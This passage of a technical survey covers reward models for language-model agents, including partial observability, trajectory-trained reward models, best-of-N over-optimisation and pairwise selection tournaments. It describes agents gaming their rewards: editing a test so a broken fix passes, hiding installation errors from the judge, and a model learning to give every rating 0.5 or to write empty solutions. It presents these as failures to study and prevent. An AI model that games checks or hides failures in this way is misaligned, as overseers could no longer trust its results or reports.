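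Lang and colleagues define overestimation as the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and underestimation as the amount by which it falls short. If a policy is optimal for the judge's expected returns but actually worse than the best policy, its apparent return is at least as high as the best policy's and its true return is lower. Its apparent return minus its true return must therefore be larger on average than the best policy's, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

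They call the first case deceptive inflation. Examples include the altered test and an agent in their paper that hides error messages from a failed software installation. The second case is overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices true return to make a better impression. If the judge believes that only half of passing runs are honest, it estimates the return of a silent honest repair at −1. Adding a long demonstration that removes all doubt raises this estimate to 0.5, so training favours the demonstration even though it lowers the true return from 1 to 0.5.

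### Better records and a model of the judge

Complete records solve the problem in this model, because Bradley–Terry comparisons of fully observed trajectories determine the return of each one up to a shared constant, and therefore the best policy. Records can also leave things out, provided that trajectories with different returns never look the same. A list of changed files would be enough to separate the honest repair from the altered test. The judge must still read it, though, and someone who skims a log of 64 turns is back to guessing. (A program that inspects the files itself doesn't depend on what the judge sees.)

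If the records can't improve, an engineer can model the judge's belief and look for returns that explain the choices given that belief. Lang and colleagues prove that, when the belief is known, the choices determine the returns up to a constant and a remaining ambiguity. The ambiguity sometimes vanishes, but it can also be large enough to permit arbitrarily bad policies. In the date example, taking the reported failure as 0, the judge's choices reveal only that

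0.9 × G(honest) + 0.1 × G(altered) = 0.6

Returns of 1 and −3 satisfy this equation, but so do 0 and 6, which would make the attempt that altered the test the better one. A second judge who sees the same line but believes that half of passing runs are honest would supply another equation, in which the two returns average −1. Only 1 and −3 satisfy both equations. This method works only if both judges assign the same values to the attempts and the engineer knows what each judge believes.

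Lang and colleagues also prove that small errors in the belief model can be tolerable, and in proof-of-concept experiments, modelling what the judge couldn't see improved performance. But a belief that was accurate when training began can become wrong as the policy changes. If 10% of passing runs involve an altered test at first, the judge's estimate of 0.6 is correct on average. If training raises that share to 60%, the true average falls to −1.4, while a judge who hasn't noticed the change still expects 0.6.

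## Training reward models on language-model agents' trajectories, 2024–2026

A judge who reads an agent's whole trajectory can notice that the agent edited a test file, but language-model agents produce very long trajectories. Shum and colleagues tested their reward model, SWE-RM, on coding trajectories, about three-quarters of which contain between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. A person would need roughly two or three hours to read one of that length, and would have to read two to compare them. Researchers have therefore taken most of their labels from automatic tests, scores from simulated environments and other language models.

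### From attempts to a score

The usual recipe has six steps.

1. Run one or more agents several times on each task, so that the data include good and bad attempts at the same thing.
2. Label each attempt by its outcome, or have a judge choose the better of two.
3. Write each record out as text, with the task, the actions and the tool results in order. SWE-RM's input also has the final code changes at the end.
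4. Fit the text into the model's context window, which is the most text it can read at once.
5. Choose an output and a loss. A single number can use the Bradley–Terry loss for pairs or a squared error for known scores. A YES or NO answer can use the ordinary loss for predicting the next token.
6. Check the scores on tasks and agents that were not in the training data.

The length of a reward model's context window can affect how many tasks are solved, because a correct attempt that doesn't fit gets no score and is never selected. With a window of 32,000 tokens, SWE-RM could score only 12.5% of its test trajectories, and choosing the best of 32 attempts solved 67.4% of tasks. With 256,000 tokens, it could score all of them, and the share of tasks solved rose to 74.4%.

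Other projects shorten the data instead. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) discard trajectories longer than 64,000 tokens. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the last 64,000 tokens and cut off the beginning, which could contain the edit that matters. Some parts of a record may be safe to drop. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of their reward model without the environment's replies or without the agent's written thoughts. Removing either one lowered the average score on nine tasks only slightly, from 61.5 to 61.2 and 61.1, while removing both lowered it to 58.3.

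### Three sources of pairs

Human comparisons of complete agent trajectories are rare. Hu and Chong list 14 trained verifiers for coding agents. Only one uses the Bradley–Terry loss and only one uses DPO, so comparisons from any source are uncommon in that field.

Most preference pairs are built from outcome labels. If an agent attempts a task eight times and succeeds three times, pairing each success with each failure gives 15 pairs, which contain no information beyond the eight labels. If the environment gives partial marks, the pairs contain less information than the marks, because a pair of trajectories scored 0.9 and 0.8 gets the same label as a pair scored 0.9 and 0.1.

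A reward model trained on single outcomes can lower its loss by learning which tasks are easy. Training on pairs of attempts at the same task prevents this, because the task's difficulty cancels and the model can lower the Bradley–Terry loss only by learning from differences between the attempts.

Language models can generate preference pairs without human labellers or a checker. In ARMAP, the method in *Scaling Autonomous Agents via Automatic Reward Modeling And Planning* (2025), a language model first explores an environment. Another model then writes a task that the recorded actions would accomplish, along with a worse trajectory for the same task. These triplets of task, good trajectory and bad trajectory are sufficient to train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. In one example from a simulated laboratory, the agent has to find a non-living thing and put it in a box in the living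 room. The reward model picks the attempt that selects a battery and goes to the living room. However, generated failures may have features that real failures lack, and a reward model could learn to recognise those features instead of poor performance.

### Learning from failed attempts

*Trial and Error* (2024) introduced exploration-based trajectory optimisation, or ETO, which uses pairs to train the agent directly.

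1. The agent learns to imitate expert trajectories.
2. It attempts the training tasks itself. If its final reward is lower than the expert's, the two trajectories form a pair.
3. DPO raises the probability of the expert's trajectory relative to the failed one.
4. The updated agent makes new attempts, which supply new failures for another round.

DPO compares the probabilities of whole trajectories, so it doesn't identify which action caused a failure. Suppose an expert's attempt and a failed one both begin by opening the date function. That step has the same history in both, so its terms cancel. Once the attempts diverge, the terms no longer cancel, so if the failed attempt sensibly reruns the test before tampering with it, the loss pushes down the probability of both actions.

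In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticise ETO for comparing only whole trajectories. They also criticise methods that compare single steps, because estimating a step's value takes many runs from that step to the end of the task, and a few runs give only a noisy estimate. Their method, HPL, adds a level between the two. It divides an expert trajectory into groups of actions, such as finding an apple and taking it out of a fridge, and has the agent produce an alternative group of the same length from the same starting point. HPL then uses DPO to train the agent on pairs of trajectories, steps and groups together.

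They tested the methods on household tasks, online shopping and database queries with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitating the expert | 60.9 |
| Also imitating the agent's own successes | 62.2 |
| ETO, pairs of whole trajectories | 63.5 |
| IPR, pairs that branch at a single step | 63.8 |
| HPL, with groups of equal length | 66.3 |
| HPL, with groups chosen by GPT-4o | 67.3 |

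Learning from failures added 1.3 points beyond the gain from the agent's own successes. Comparing steps instead of whole trajectories added almost nothing more, which supports Gao and colleagues' view that finer comparisons alone are not enough. But HPL also introduces the group pairs in order of difficulty, from short groups with an obvious winner to long, closely matched ones. Without this ordering, its score fell from 67.8 to 65.3 in a single run. More than half of HPL's lead over ETO may therefore come from the order of the examples rather than from comparing at several levels.

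### Explicit, implicit and prompted scores

AgentRM trains a separate model to choose among an agent's attempts without changing the agent itself, which ETO does change. Xia and colleagues compared three ways to build such a model.

The explicit version is trained on a search tree. The agent tries several actions from a promising state and finishes the task from each result. Each state's value is the average of the final rewards reached from it, and a language model with a numerical output is trained to predict that value using a squared error. The implicit version uses 16 complete attempts per task. Its score is DPO's log-ratio between a trained model and a reference model, but the ratio is fitted to the final reward instead of to preference pairs. The prompted version uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, prompted to pick the best attempt without further training.

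A single attempt without a reward model scored 52.7 on average across the nine tasks. When a reward model chose one of five attempts, the average was 61.5 with the explicit model, 54.7 with the implicit one and 52.1 with the prompted one. These figures may understate what the reward models contribute, because the single attempt always used the most probable tokens, while the five were random samples, which can be worse individually. In a science simulation, the attempts that the implicit model chose scored only 35.4, compared with 48.5 for the single attempt. A random choice from the same five attempts would have been a better baseline.

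AgentRM's explicit reward model was trained on only three of the nine tasks, using one agent based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It raised the average score of an agent based on the 70-billion-parameter version from 62.4 to 74.9. Xia and colleagues also found that fine-tuning an agent on one task made it worse at others, while fine-tuning a reward model on one task mostly helped with the rest. On the three training tasks, AgentRM scored 71.0, 94.8 and 76.1 by choosing from five attempts, compared with 65.7, 73.4 and 62.5 for ETO, which makes only one attempt. The extra attempts account for part of AgentRM's lead.

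### Step rewards from ranked trajectories

*Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of trajectories to produce a reward for every step. Liu, Wang and colleagues first called the method OPRL and later renamed it iStar.

1. The agent makes eight attempts at each task, and a checker or a language-model judge divides them into good and bad.
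2. DPO trains a second language model on pairs of good and bad attempts, with the agent's previous version as the reference.
3. Each action gets a reward equal to the log-ratio of its probabilities under the two models:

r(a) = β log[π_φ(a | history) / π_old(a | history)]

4. The agent's update adds two comparisons: how its whole attempt did against the other attempts, and how each step's reward compares with the average step.

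Suppose that at one step the agent's previous version corrects the date function with probability 0.8 and edits the test with probability 0.2. After training on the pairs, the second model assigns these actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With β = 0.05, the correction gets a reward of 0.006 and the edit gets −0.035.

Many sets of step rewards can have the same total, as the two attempts to repair the date program showed. iStar's rewards are less arbitrary because the action probabilities at each step must add up to one, so raising one lowers others. If the total for every possible trajectory were known, this constraint would determine the reward for each step. In practice, the preference pairs cover a tiny fraction of trajectories, and the network has to estimate the totals for the rest.

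Liu and colleagues also prove that the step rewards add up to the attempt's true utility, apart from terms that don't affect which policy is best. The proof assumes that the judges' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward model fits them perfectly. But in two of their three test environments, a success always beats a failure, and no finite scores fit such labels exactly.

In an online shopping simulation, an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B and trained with step rewards bought the right item in 86.5% of tasks, compared with 77.4% for the same reinforcement learning algorithm without them. In a box-pushing puzzle, the success rates were 91.7% with step rewards and 86.3% without. In a single shopping run, the agent succeeded in 82.0% of tasks when each token had its own reward, compared with 89.1% when each step did.

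In the third environment, SOTOPIA, agents pursue private goals in conversation, and GPT-4o rates their success from 0 to 10. Scores rose by up to 0.14 points from a baseline of 7.92 and by up to 0.48 points from a baseline of 6.68, or about 2% and 7%. The paper reports these gains as improvements of up to 14% and 48%.

### SWE-RM: learning from test results alone

SWE-RM (December 2025) uses test results instead of comparisons to label its training data. Shum and colleagues ran three language models on software tasks from four collections and recorded more than 400,000 attempts. They removed incomplete attempts, faulty tool calls and tasks that no attempt solved, which left about 100,000 trajectories. The tests used for labelling fail before a correct repair and pass after it.

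The reward model answers YES or NO to whether the agent resolved the request, and its score is

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

so probabilities of 0.6 for YES and 0.2 for NO give 0.75. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with two answers about one trajectory in place of two trajectories.

Using SWE-RM to pick the best of 32 attempts raised the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. Reward models trained on more than 20,000 trajectories usually chose better as the number of candidates grew, but with fewer than 5,000, results could get worse, because each extra candidate is another chance for a bad attempt to get a mistakenly high score.

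### Ranking, separation and calibration

Shum and colleagues measure three properties of a score. Ranking is how often the highest-scoring attempt at a task is correct. Separation, measured by the AUC, is the probability that a random successful attempt outscores a random failed one, where the two may come from different tasks and ties count as half. Calibration is how closely scores match success rates. The expected calibration error is the average gap between mean score and success rate across groups of attempts with similar scores, weighted by group size.

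A score can do well on any of these and badly on another. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts at an easy task and one of ten attempts at a hard task.

| How the model scores attempts | Chosen attempts that are correct | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for everything on the easy task, 0.1 on the hard one | 50%, the same as chance | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.98 for every success, 0.94 for every failure | 100% | 1.00 | 0.46 |
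| Easy task: success 0.3, failure 0.2. Hard task: success 0.9, failure 0.8 | 100% | 0.19 | 0.69 |

The top-row model's scores depend only on how easy the task is. They are perfectly calibrated and separate successes from failures well, but they are useless for choosing between attempts at the same task. The bottom-row model's scores always identify the correct attempt within a task, but they are misleading for comparing attempts at different tasks.

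The mix of labels in SWE-RM's training data affected calibration much more than ranking. These are the results for Qwen3-Coder-Max.

| Successes to failures in training | AUC | Calibration error | Tasks solved, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

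Much of the calibration error probably comes from a mismatch in success rates. Max succeeds 67% of the time, while a 1:8 mix contains 11% successes. A model that always output 0.11 would have an error of 0.56, close to the 0.541 in the table. The same calculation gives 0.17 for the 1:1 mix, also close to the table's value, but it fits the 1:4 mix less well. Adding a constant to the log-odds of every score could correct this kind of error without changing any ranking.

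### Why one model made training collapse

The two reward models produced nearly equal gains in selection, but only one supported stable reinforcement learning. That model had better separation, with an AUC 0.095 higher, and about a third of the calibration error. Shum and colleagues conclude that training needs separation and calibration as well as ranking.

Both reward models learned from 20,000 trajectories. The stable model's data had two successes for every failure and came from several agents and task collections. The other model's data had four failures for every success and came from one task collection and an agent unlike the one being trained. Any of these differences could have contributed to the collapse, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one.

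The model in the top row of the toy example is a counterexample to Shum and colleagues' argument that a calibrated score gives the same average update as the true labels. It is perfectly calibrated but gives every attempt at a task the same reward, so the agent learns nothing about which attempts were better. The training algorithm that Shum and colleagues use also compares each attempt with others at the same task, which cancels any error those attempts share. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, prove that with this kind of training a score may be off by any amount, provided the error is the same for all attempts at a task. The important property seems to be how well the score separates good from bad attempts within each task, which an AUC that pools all tasks measures only indirectly.

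For their main training experiment, Shum and colleagues combined SWE-RM's score with test results to make the reward. An attempt that passed the tests got 1 plus its SWE-RM score, one that failed got the score alone, and an unfinished one got the score minus 0.5, so no failed attempt could beat a passing one. The resulting agent solved 54.8% of tasks, compared with 51.8% when it trained on tests alone. On four other benchmarks, training on SWE-RM alone worked about as well as training on tests alone. Training on another, poorly calibrated reward model worked much worse on all four (15.0% against 30.0% on Terminal Bench), but that model had learned from only 5,000 trajectories.

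SWE-RM's advantage shrinks with agents it wasn't trained on. Yao and colleagues used it to choose among eight attempts per task from each of two newer agents. With Nemotron 3 Ultra, the attempts it chose solved 61.6% of tasks, compared with 58.6% for a random choice and 76.2% for a perfect selector. With Qwen 3.6 27B, the figures were 67.6%, 64.5% and 78.6%. These agents also ran in different software from the agents that produced most of SWE-RM's training data, so the change of language model may not be the only reason.

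### Labels from everyday use

Benchmark problems come with tests, but much real programming work has no test that defines success. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues released a critic trained on about 150,000 segments of real conversations between programmers and a coding agent. Each segment begins with a request and ends when the agent declares the work finished.

Wang and colleagues' main label is code survival, the fraction of the agent's lines that remain when the project accepts the change. Only 4% of the stretches have this label. To use the rest, they had OpenAI's o3 model mark 24 features in every stretch. Thirteen describe the agent's behaviour, such as skipping tests or misunderstanding the request. Nine describe the user's reaction in the next message, such as frustration or a demand to undo the work, and two describe technical failures outside the agent's control. They then trained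 a small language model to predict both the features and survival.

The critic had an AUC of 0.69 for predicting whether all of the code survived. A version trained without the features had 0.65, and one trained only on benchmark problems had 0.45, which is worse than guessing. When the label was instead whether the project accepted the change at all, adding the features lowered the AUC from 0.64 to 0.58.

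Wang and colleagues also used the critic to choose from eight attempts at each SWE-bench problem, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. It picked a correct attempt 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice and 63.6% for the critic without the features. These figures cover only the 148 problems on which some attempts succeeded and others failed. Over all 500 problems, the gain over random choice falls from 15.9 points to 4.7. When the critic chose from four attempts by the same agent, its gains were much smaller, at 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from telling the two agents apart and favouring the better one.

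### A verdict with reasons

SWE-RM and the critic output numbers, but Hu and Chong's SWE-Critix takes one trajectory at a time and outputs an explanation followed by YES or NO. To create its training examples, Hu and Chong give GPT-5.5 a successful and a failed attempt at the same problem and have it explain why one worked and the other didn't. They rewrite these explanations so that each refers to a single attempt, and fine-tune a 30-billion-parameter model on them. They then train the model with reinforcement learning on about ten times as many trajectories, with a reward of 1 if its answer agrees with the tests and −1 if it doesn't.

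SWE-Critix's accuracy on new problems rose from 57% before training to 66% after fine-tuning and 78% after reinforcement learning. However, 66% of the test trajectories are successes, so a model that always answered YES would match the fine-tuned version. A fairer measure averages the accuracy on successes and on failures. Always answering YES scores 50% on this measure, the fine-tuned model 65% and the final model 75%. The final model still accepts 36% of failed attempts. All the trajectories came from the same agent, so the results don't show how well SWE-Critix would judge another agent's trajectories.

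### Predicting success before an attempt ends

An agent often makes its decisive mistake early and then spends hours on the wrong idea. Predicting the final reward from an unfinished attempt could save much of that time.

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, trained a small network called Precog-RM to do this. It turns each action and observation into a list of numbers and combines them into a single point for the attempt so far. A few finished attempts at the same task supply two reference points, the average success and the average failure. The predicted probability of success is

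P(success) = σ(distance to failure − distance to success)

An attempt at a distance of 1 from the average success and 3 from the average failure has a predicted probability of 88%.

On new customer service tasks, a version of Precog-RM trained on unfinished attempts stopped 45% of attempts early when it required 90% confidence. It was correct on 84% of those and saved 20% of all steps. On medical diagnosis tasks, its predictions were close to chance. Precog-RM works fairly well on agents absent from its training data, but on an unfamiliar benchmark it does no better than an untrained network.

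Gill and colleagues then used it during reinforcement learning, stopping attempts early and using its prediction as the reward. The agent solved 20.8% of test tasks before training and 35.0% after normal training. With a cautious setting, early stopping cut computation by 10% and the agent solved 35.6%. A less cautious setting cut computation by 47%, but the agent solved only 31.9%, keeping 78% of the improvement from normal training.

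Yao and colleagues prompt a language model, instead of training a reward model, to grade unfinished attempts with criteria written for the task, such as whether the agent reproduced the bug before editing. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on attempts cut off at 40 turns scored 51.6% on new problems, compared with 49.7% for training on complete attempts and tests, and used 53% fewer tokens. That saving excludes the tokens used to write the criteria, which required GPT-5.6 Sol to study finished attempts and their test results. The grades agreed with the tests on only 61% of pairs. Some of the disagreement may be useful, because an agent can work well for 40 turns and still fail later.

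### What comparisons can add to outcome labels

If reliable tests exist and passing them is all that matters, comparisons add little. Training on pairs built from test results cancels out the difficulty of the task, which should help with ranking, but the scores lose the absolute meaning needed to decide whether an attempt is good enough to submit. Shum, Xia, Hu and Chong all trained their models without a pairwise loss, so their experiments don't show which effect is larger on the same trajectories.

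Comparing two trajectories is more useful when they have the same outcome label, as when one honestly repairs the date program and the other alters the test. A judge who reads both records can prefer the honest one, or the clearer one if both are honest.

Preference pairs also help when there is no checker, as in SOTOPIA's conversations, but only if the judge compares the conversations with each other. Liu and colleagues built their SOTOPIA pairs by treating ratings above 6 as good and the rest as bad. A conversation rated 9 is therefore never paired with one rated 7, although that difference might be what the reward model needs to learn.

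Human labeling would probably be most useful for comparing attempts that the tests can't separate. If five of eight attempts pass, the test results already determine which attempt is better in the 15 pairs that contain one pass and one failure. A person would need to compare only the five passing attempts, and could rank them after reading each record once, which would give preferences for all ten pairs.

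## Choosing and searching with a learned score, 2019–2026

After training a reward model, engineers still have to find an output that scores highly. They can't search every session a coding agent might produce, so they sample several attempts and keep the best, build an output piece by piece, or train the policy towards high scores. These methods take the place of the exact search used in the 2000s, and an experiment in machine translation suggests that exact search can be much worse.

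### When exact search returns nothing

A translation model gives each candidate a probability, the product of its tokens' probabilities. Beam search keeps only a few partial translations, so it can miss the most probable translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes an exact search algorithm. Because each extra token lowers the probability, the algorithm can abandon a partial translation once its probability falls below that of the best complete translation found so far. Stahlberg and Byrne translated 2,169 English sentences into German and measured overlap with human translations using BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100.

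| Search | Missed the most probable translation | Sentences whose most probable translation was empty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | – | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 57.7% | – | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half the sentences, the model assigned its highest probability to an empty translation. A translation's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so longer translations tend to have lower probabilities. A 30-token translation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7 has a total probability of about 1 in 44,000, which is lower than that of an empty translation with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Beam search did well only because it missed these empty outputs. Widening the beam to 100 made the search ten times slower and made the translations too short, yet the search still missed the most probable output for 53.6% of sentences. *Neural Machine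 Translation* (2019), a review, also shows quality peaking at a beam of 10.

The model's scores were still useful for comparing translations of equal length. On the shorter sentences, where the slower constrained searches could finish, exact search scored 37.9 when given the length of the human translation, compared with 37.0 for a beam of 10. Dividing the log-probability by the length brought exact search to 36.4. Banning very short outputs didn't work, because the search then favoured translations only a little longer than the minimum. *Jam or Cream First?* (2022) reports that a different training loss reduced both search errors and model errors, which seems a better remedy than relying on an inexact search to miss bad translations that the model scores highly.

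This score was not learned from preference judgments, but a reward model has the same weakness wherever its training data are sparse. Loss-augmented inference would have found the empty translation during training and lowered its score.

### Why more candidates can hurt

In best-of-N selection, drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one attempt is right, but it also gives the reward model more chances to make a serious mistake. If each wrong attempt independently has a 1% chance of outscoring every right one, then with 100 wrong attempts there is a 63% chance of selecting a wrong one.

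The two effects can be combined. If an agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts and the learned score overrates 1% of its failures in this way, best-of-N succeeds when the sample contains at least one correct attempt and no overrated failure.

| Attempts sampled | Chance that the chosen attempt is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 35 | 60% |
| 100 | 38% |
| 300 | 6% |

With 300 attempts, a correct one is almost certainly in the sample, but the selector does hardly better than taking the first attempt.

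Researchers often measure how hard a method pushes on the score by how far it moves the policy. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of an output's new probability divided by its old one. For best-of-N it is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

This is 1.84 nats (units of natural logarithm) at N = 16, 3.62 at N = 100 and 5.91 at N = 1,000. To derive the formula, let u be the share of the policy's outputs that score below the chosen one. For a single sample, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is N·u^(N−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the divergence. Ties between scores make the true divergence smaller.

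### Over-optimisation in experiments and theory

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the damage in 2022. Human judgements of every output would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model stand in for the human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised against the smaller ones, and checked what happened to the large one's score. It first rose and then fell. For best-of-N, a simple curve fitted the results well:

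true score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the true score peaks at a divergence of 4 nats, or about 148 samples, and returns to its starting level only after about 24 million. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the fall. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve and needed far more divergence for a similar gain, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal over-optimisation across methods.

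Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a theory of why this happens. They compare best-of-N with some better policy and measure regret, the gap in true reward between the two. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and N is large enough, then up to constant and logarithmic factors

regret ≤ C/N + ε√N

Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's outputs. C measures coverage, or how readily the starting policy produces what the better policy would. If the better policy simply keeps a tenth of the starting policy's outputs, C is 10.

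The first term falls as N grows because a larger set of samples is more likely to include a good output. The second rises because best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely as it would be with a single sample. If the outputs that become more likely are the ones with the largest errors, the mean squared error of the selected outputs can be N times ε². With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound falls from 0.54 at N = 20 to 0.19 at N = 160, then rises to 0.33 at N = 1,000.

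Huang and colleagues also construct problems on which regret does grow as ε√N, so a tighter proof couldn't remove the second term. No algorithm can guarantee regret much below √C·ε, about 0.03 here, and best-of-N can do worse than that whatever N is. It is nearly optimal when the better policy raises no output's probability by more than a moderate factor, as when keeping the best tenth. But someone still has to choose N, and the right value can differ between prompts.

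### Penalising drift

Policy training can optimize the score much harder than best-of-N, because it can raise an output's probability by any factor. The usual safeguard subtracts a penalty from the average score, equal to β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The earlier analysis of chatbot training showed that the ideal solution multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/β), where r is its score, so the penalty is a weak safeguard against rare outputs with very high scores.

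Huang and colleagues instead use a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the change in probability. Its solution multiplies each output's probability by

max(0, (r − λ)/β)

where λ is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. An output's probability now grows in a straight line with its score.

Suppose the starting policy gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, and both the true reward and the reward model's score for it are 0.5. It gives a good answer 9.9% of the time, for which both are 0.8. The other 0.1% of its answers are worthless, but the reward model scores them at 1.

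| Method | Ordinary | Good | Overrated | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.53 |
| Best of 16 | 19% | 80% | 2% | 0.73 |
| Best of 1,000 | 0% | 37% | 63% | 0.29 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 1% | 64% | 35% | 0.52 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 30% | 65% | 5% | 0.67 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.05 | 36% | 63% | 1% | 0.68 |

Doubling β almost closes the gap between the two penalties, and choosing the best of 16 samples does better than either. But an engineer who sees only the scores would prefer the best of 1,000.

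Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, applies the chi-squared solution without training the policy. It samples N outputs to estimate λ, then draws new outputs and accepts each with a probability proportional to the multiplier above. For a fixed β, its guarantee still holds as N grows. In a test on school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell with more samples, while that of InferenceTimePessimism levelled off. The engineer still has to tune β, and the best value depends on coverage and error, which are usually unknown.

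All these guarantees depend on the reward model's average error. Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) proved that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. They also proved that, for any fixed level of error, some data distributions allow a reward model to meet that level while a policy trained on it can still perform very badly, even with a penalty on drift. In the example above, the reward model's mean squared error is only 0.001, yet a policy that maximised the score without a penalty would give worthless answers every time.

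Noam Razin and colleagues (2025) identified another reason accuracy isn't enough. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy usually produces, training can be extremely slow, even when the ranking is perfect. For a policy that chooses between a right and a wrong attempt with equal probability, the gradient that favours the right one is a quarter of the score gap, so scores of 1 and 0 give 0.25, while 0.51 and 0.50 give 0.0025. Best-of-N would make the same choice in both cases. (Some training algorithms divide rewards by their spread, which undoes this particular change of scale.) A less accurate reward model with more varied scores can therefore train a better policy in the same time. The spread also depends on the policy, so a good reward model for one agent can be a poor one for another.

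### A tournament between attempts

Best-of-N needs a selector that can distinguish good attempts from bad ones, but language models that score attempts one at a time often fail to do this. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem on which a model gave 12 of its own 16 solutions the maximum score of 10. It chose one that was too slow for large inputs. When the same model compared solutions in pairs, it identified the difference in method and chose a correct solution.

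Comparing every pair of 16 solutions takes 120 comparisons. V1 uses fewer, typically 16 to 48, in two phases.

1. It pairs the solutions at random, then adds comparisons for any that have had too few, against opponents with similar results so far.
2. It sorts the solutions by their results and compares close neighbours, preferably ones that haven't met. Swiss-system chess tournaments work in much the same way. This continues until the budget runs out.

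In each comparison, the model rates both solutions from 1 to 10. Each solution's result is its win rate, which weights each comparison by the difference in ratings divided by 9, with a small minimum weight so that ties still count. A solution that wins one comparison 9 to 3 and loses another 7 to 6 has a weighted win rate of 86%, because the win counts six times as much as the loss.

With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, choosing from 16 solutions by a tournament of pairwise comparisons solved 73.3% of the problems in the CodeContests benchmark, compared with 66.1% for pointwise scores. Pairwise selection also did better when both methods had the same number of model calls, though extra computation could explain part of the advantage with GPT-OSS-20B. With 64 calls, a smaller model averaged about 45% on programming benchmarks using pairwise selection and 33% using pointwise scores.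 How the pairs were chosen mattered less than comparing solutions in pairs. On 131 recent programming problems, V1 scored 76.3% and random pairing scored 72.5%, a difference of five problems.

The most relevant test for agents used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software repairs. An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash made eight attempts at each repair, and the same model chose one of them. The first attempt solved 26.3% of problems, pointwise selection solved 28.3% and the tournament solved 33.3%. The model received only the problem description and the code changes, not the trajectories. In the date program example, the code changes would show that one attempt had changed the test instead of the function, but not how either agent had reached its answer.

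Singh and colleagues also trained a single model to write solutions and compare them, which created new ways to exploit the reward. When a middling rating earned partial credit, the model learned to rate every solution 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They fixed this by rewarding a rating only if it was within 0.2 of the truth. When the training pairs could contain two wrong solutions, the model could learn to write empty ones, which are easy to judge correctly. They prevented this by requiring at least one correct solution in every pair. With both fixes, joint training also improved the solutions by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning on three benchmarks.

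### Expected scores and pivots

A language model that prints a score discards information. Say it gives one trajectory a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4. It would most likely print 5 for both, but the expected scores are 4.6 and 4.9. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, released in July 2026, use this expected score to judge whole trajectories without training a reward model:

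R = average over criteria and repetitions of Σ p(v)·φ(v)

where p(v) is the probability of score token v and φ(v) is its numerical value. The model reads two trajectories side by side and scores both.

The formula has three quantities that can be increased. Kwok and colleagues tested the effect of increasing each one by measuring how often Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a successful trajectory above a failed one on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

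| What they increased | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Score tokens, from 1 to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Repeated evaluations, from 1 to 16 | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| Criteria, from one to three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The three criteria are whether the trajectory meets the task's requirements, whether its output has the right format, and whether its logs are free of signs of failure. Repetition reduces random variation but not consistent bias, so its benefits level off.

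In one comparison of printed and expected scores, two agents had to speed up a database query without changing its output, but only one properly checked that the output was the same. Over 100 evaluations, printed scores from 1 to 5 favoured the correct trajectory 12 times and tied 88 times. Breaking the ties at random would have given about 56 correct choices. Expected scores chose correctly 69 times on the same scale and 77 times on a 20-point scale. However, the 20-point expected scores ranked the wrong trajectory higher 23 times. The printed scores never did, and their ties let an engineer see that the judge couldn't tell the two trajectories apart.

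To select from N trajectories, Kwok and colleagues use a pivot tournament.

1. They arrange the trajectories in a random ring and compare neighbours. Each trajectory comes first in one comparison and second in the other, which offsets any preference for a position.
2. The k trajectories with the best results become pivots.
3. Every other trajectory meets every pivot, and the pivots meet one another.
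4. The trajectory with the highest average result wins.

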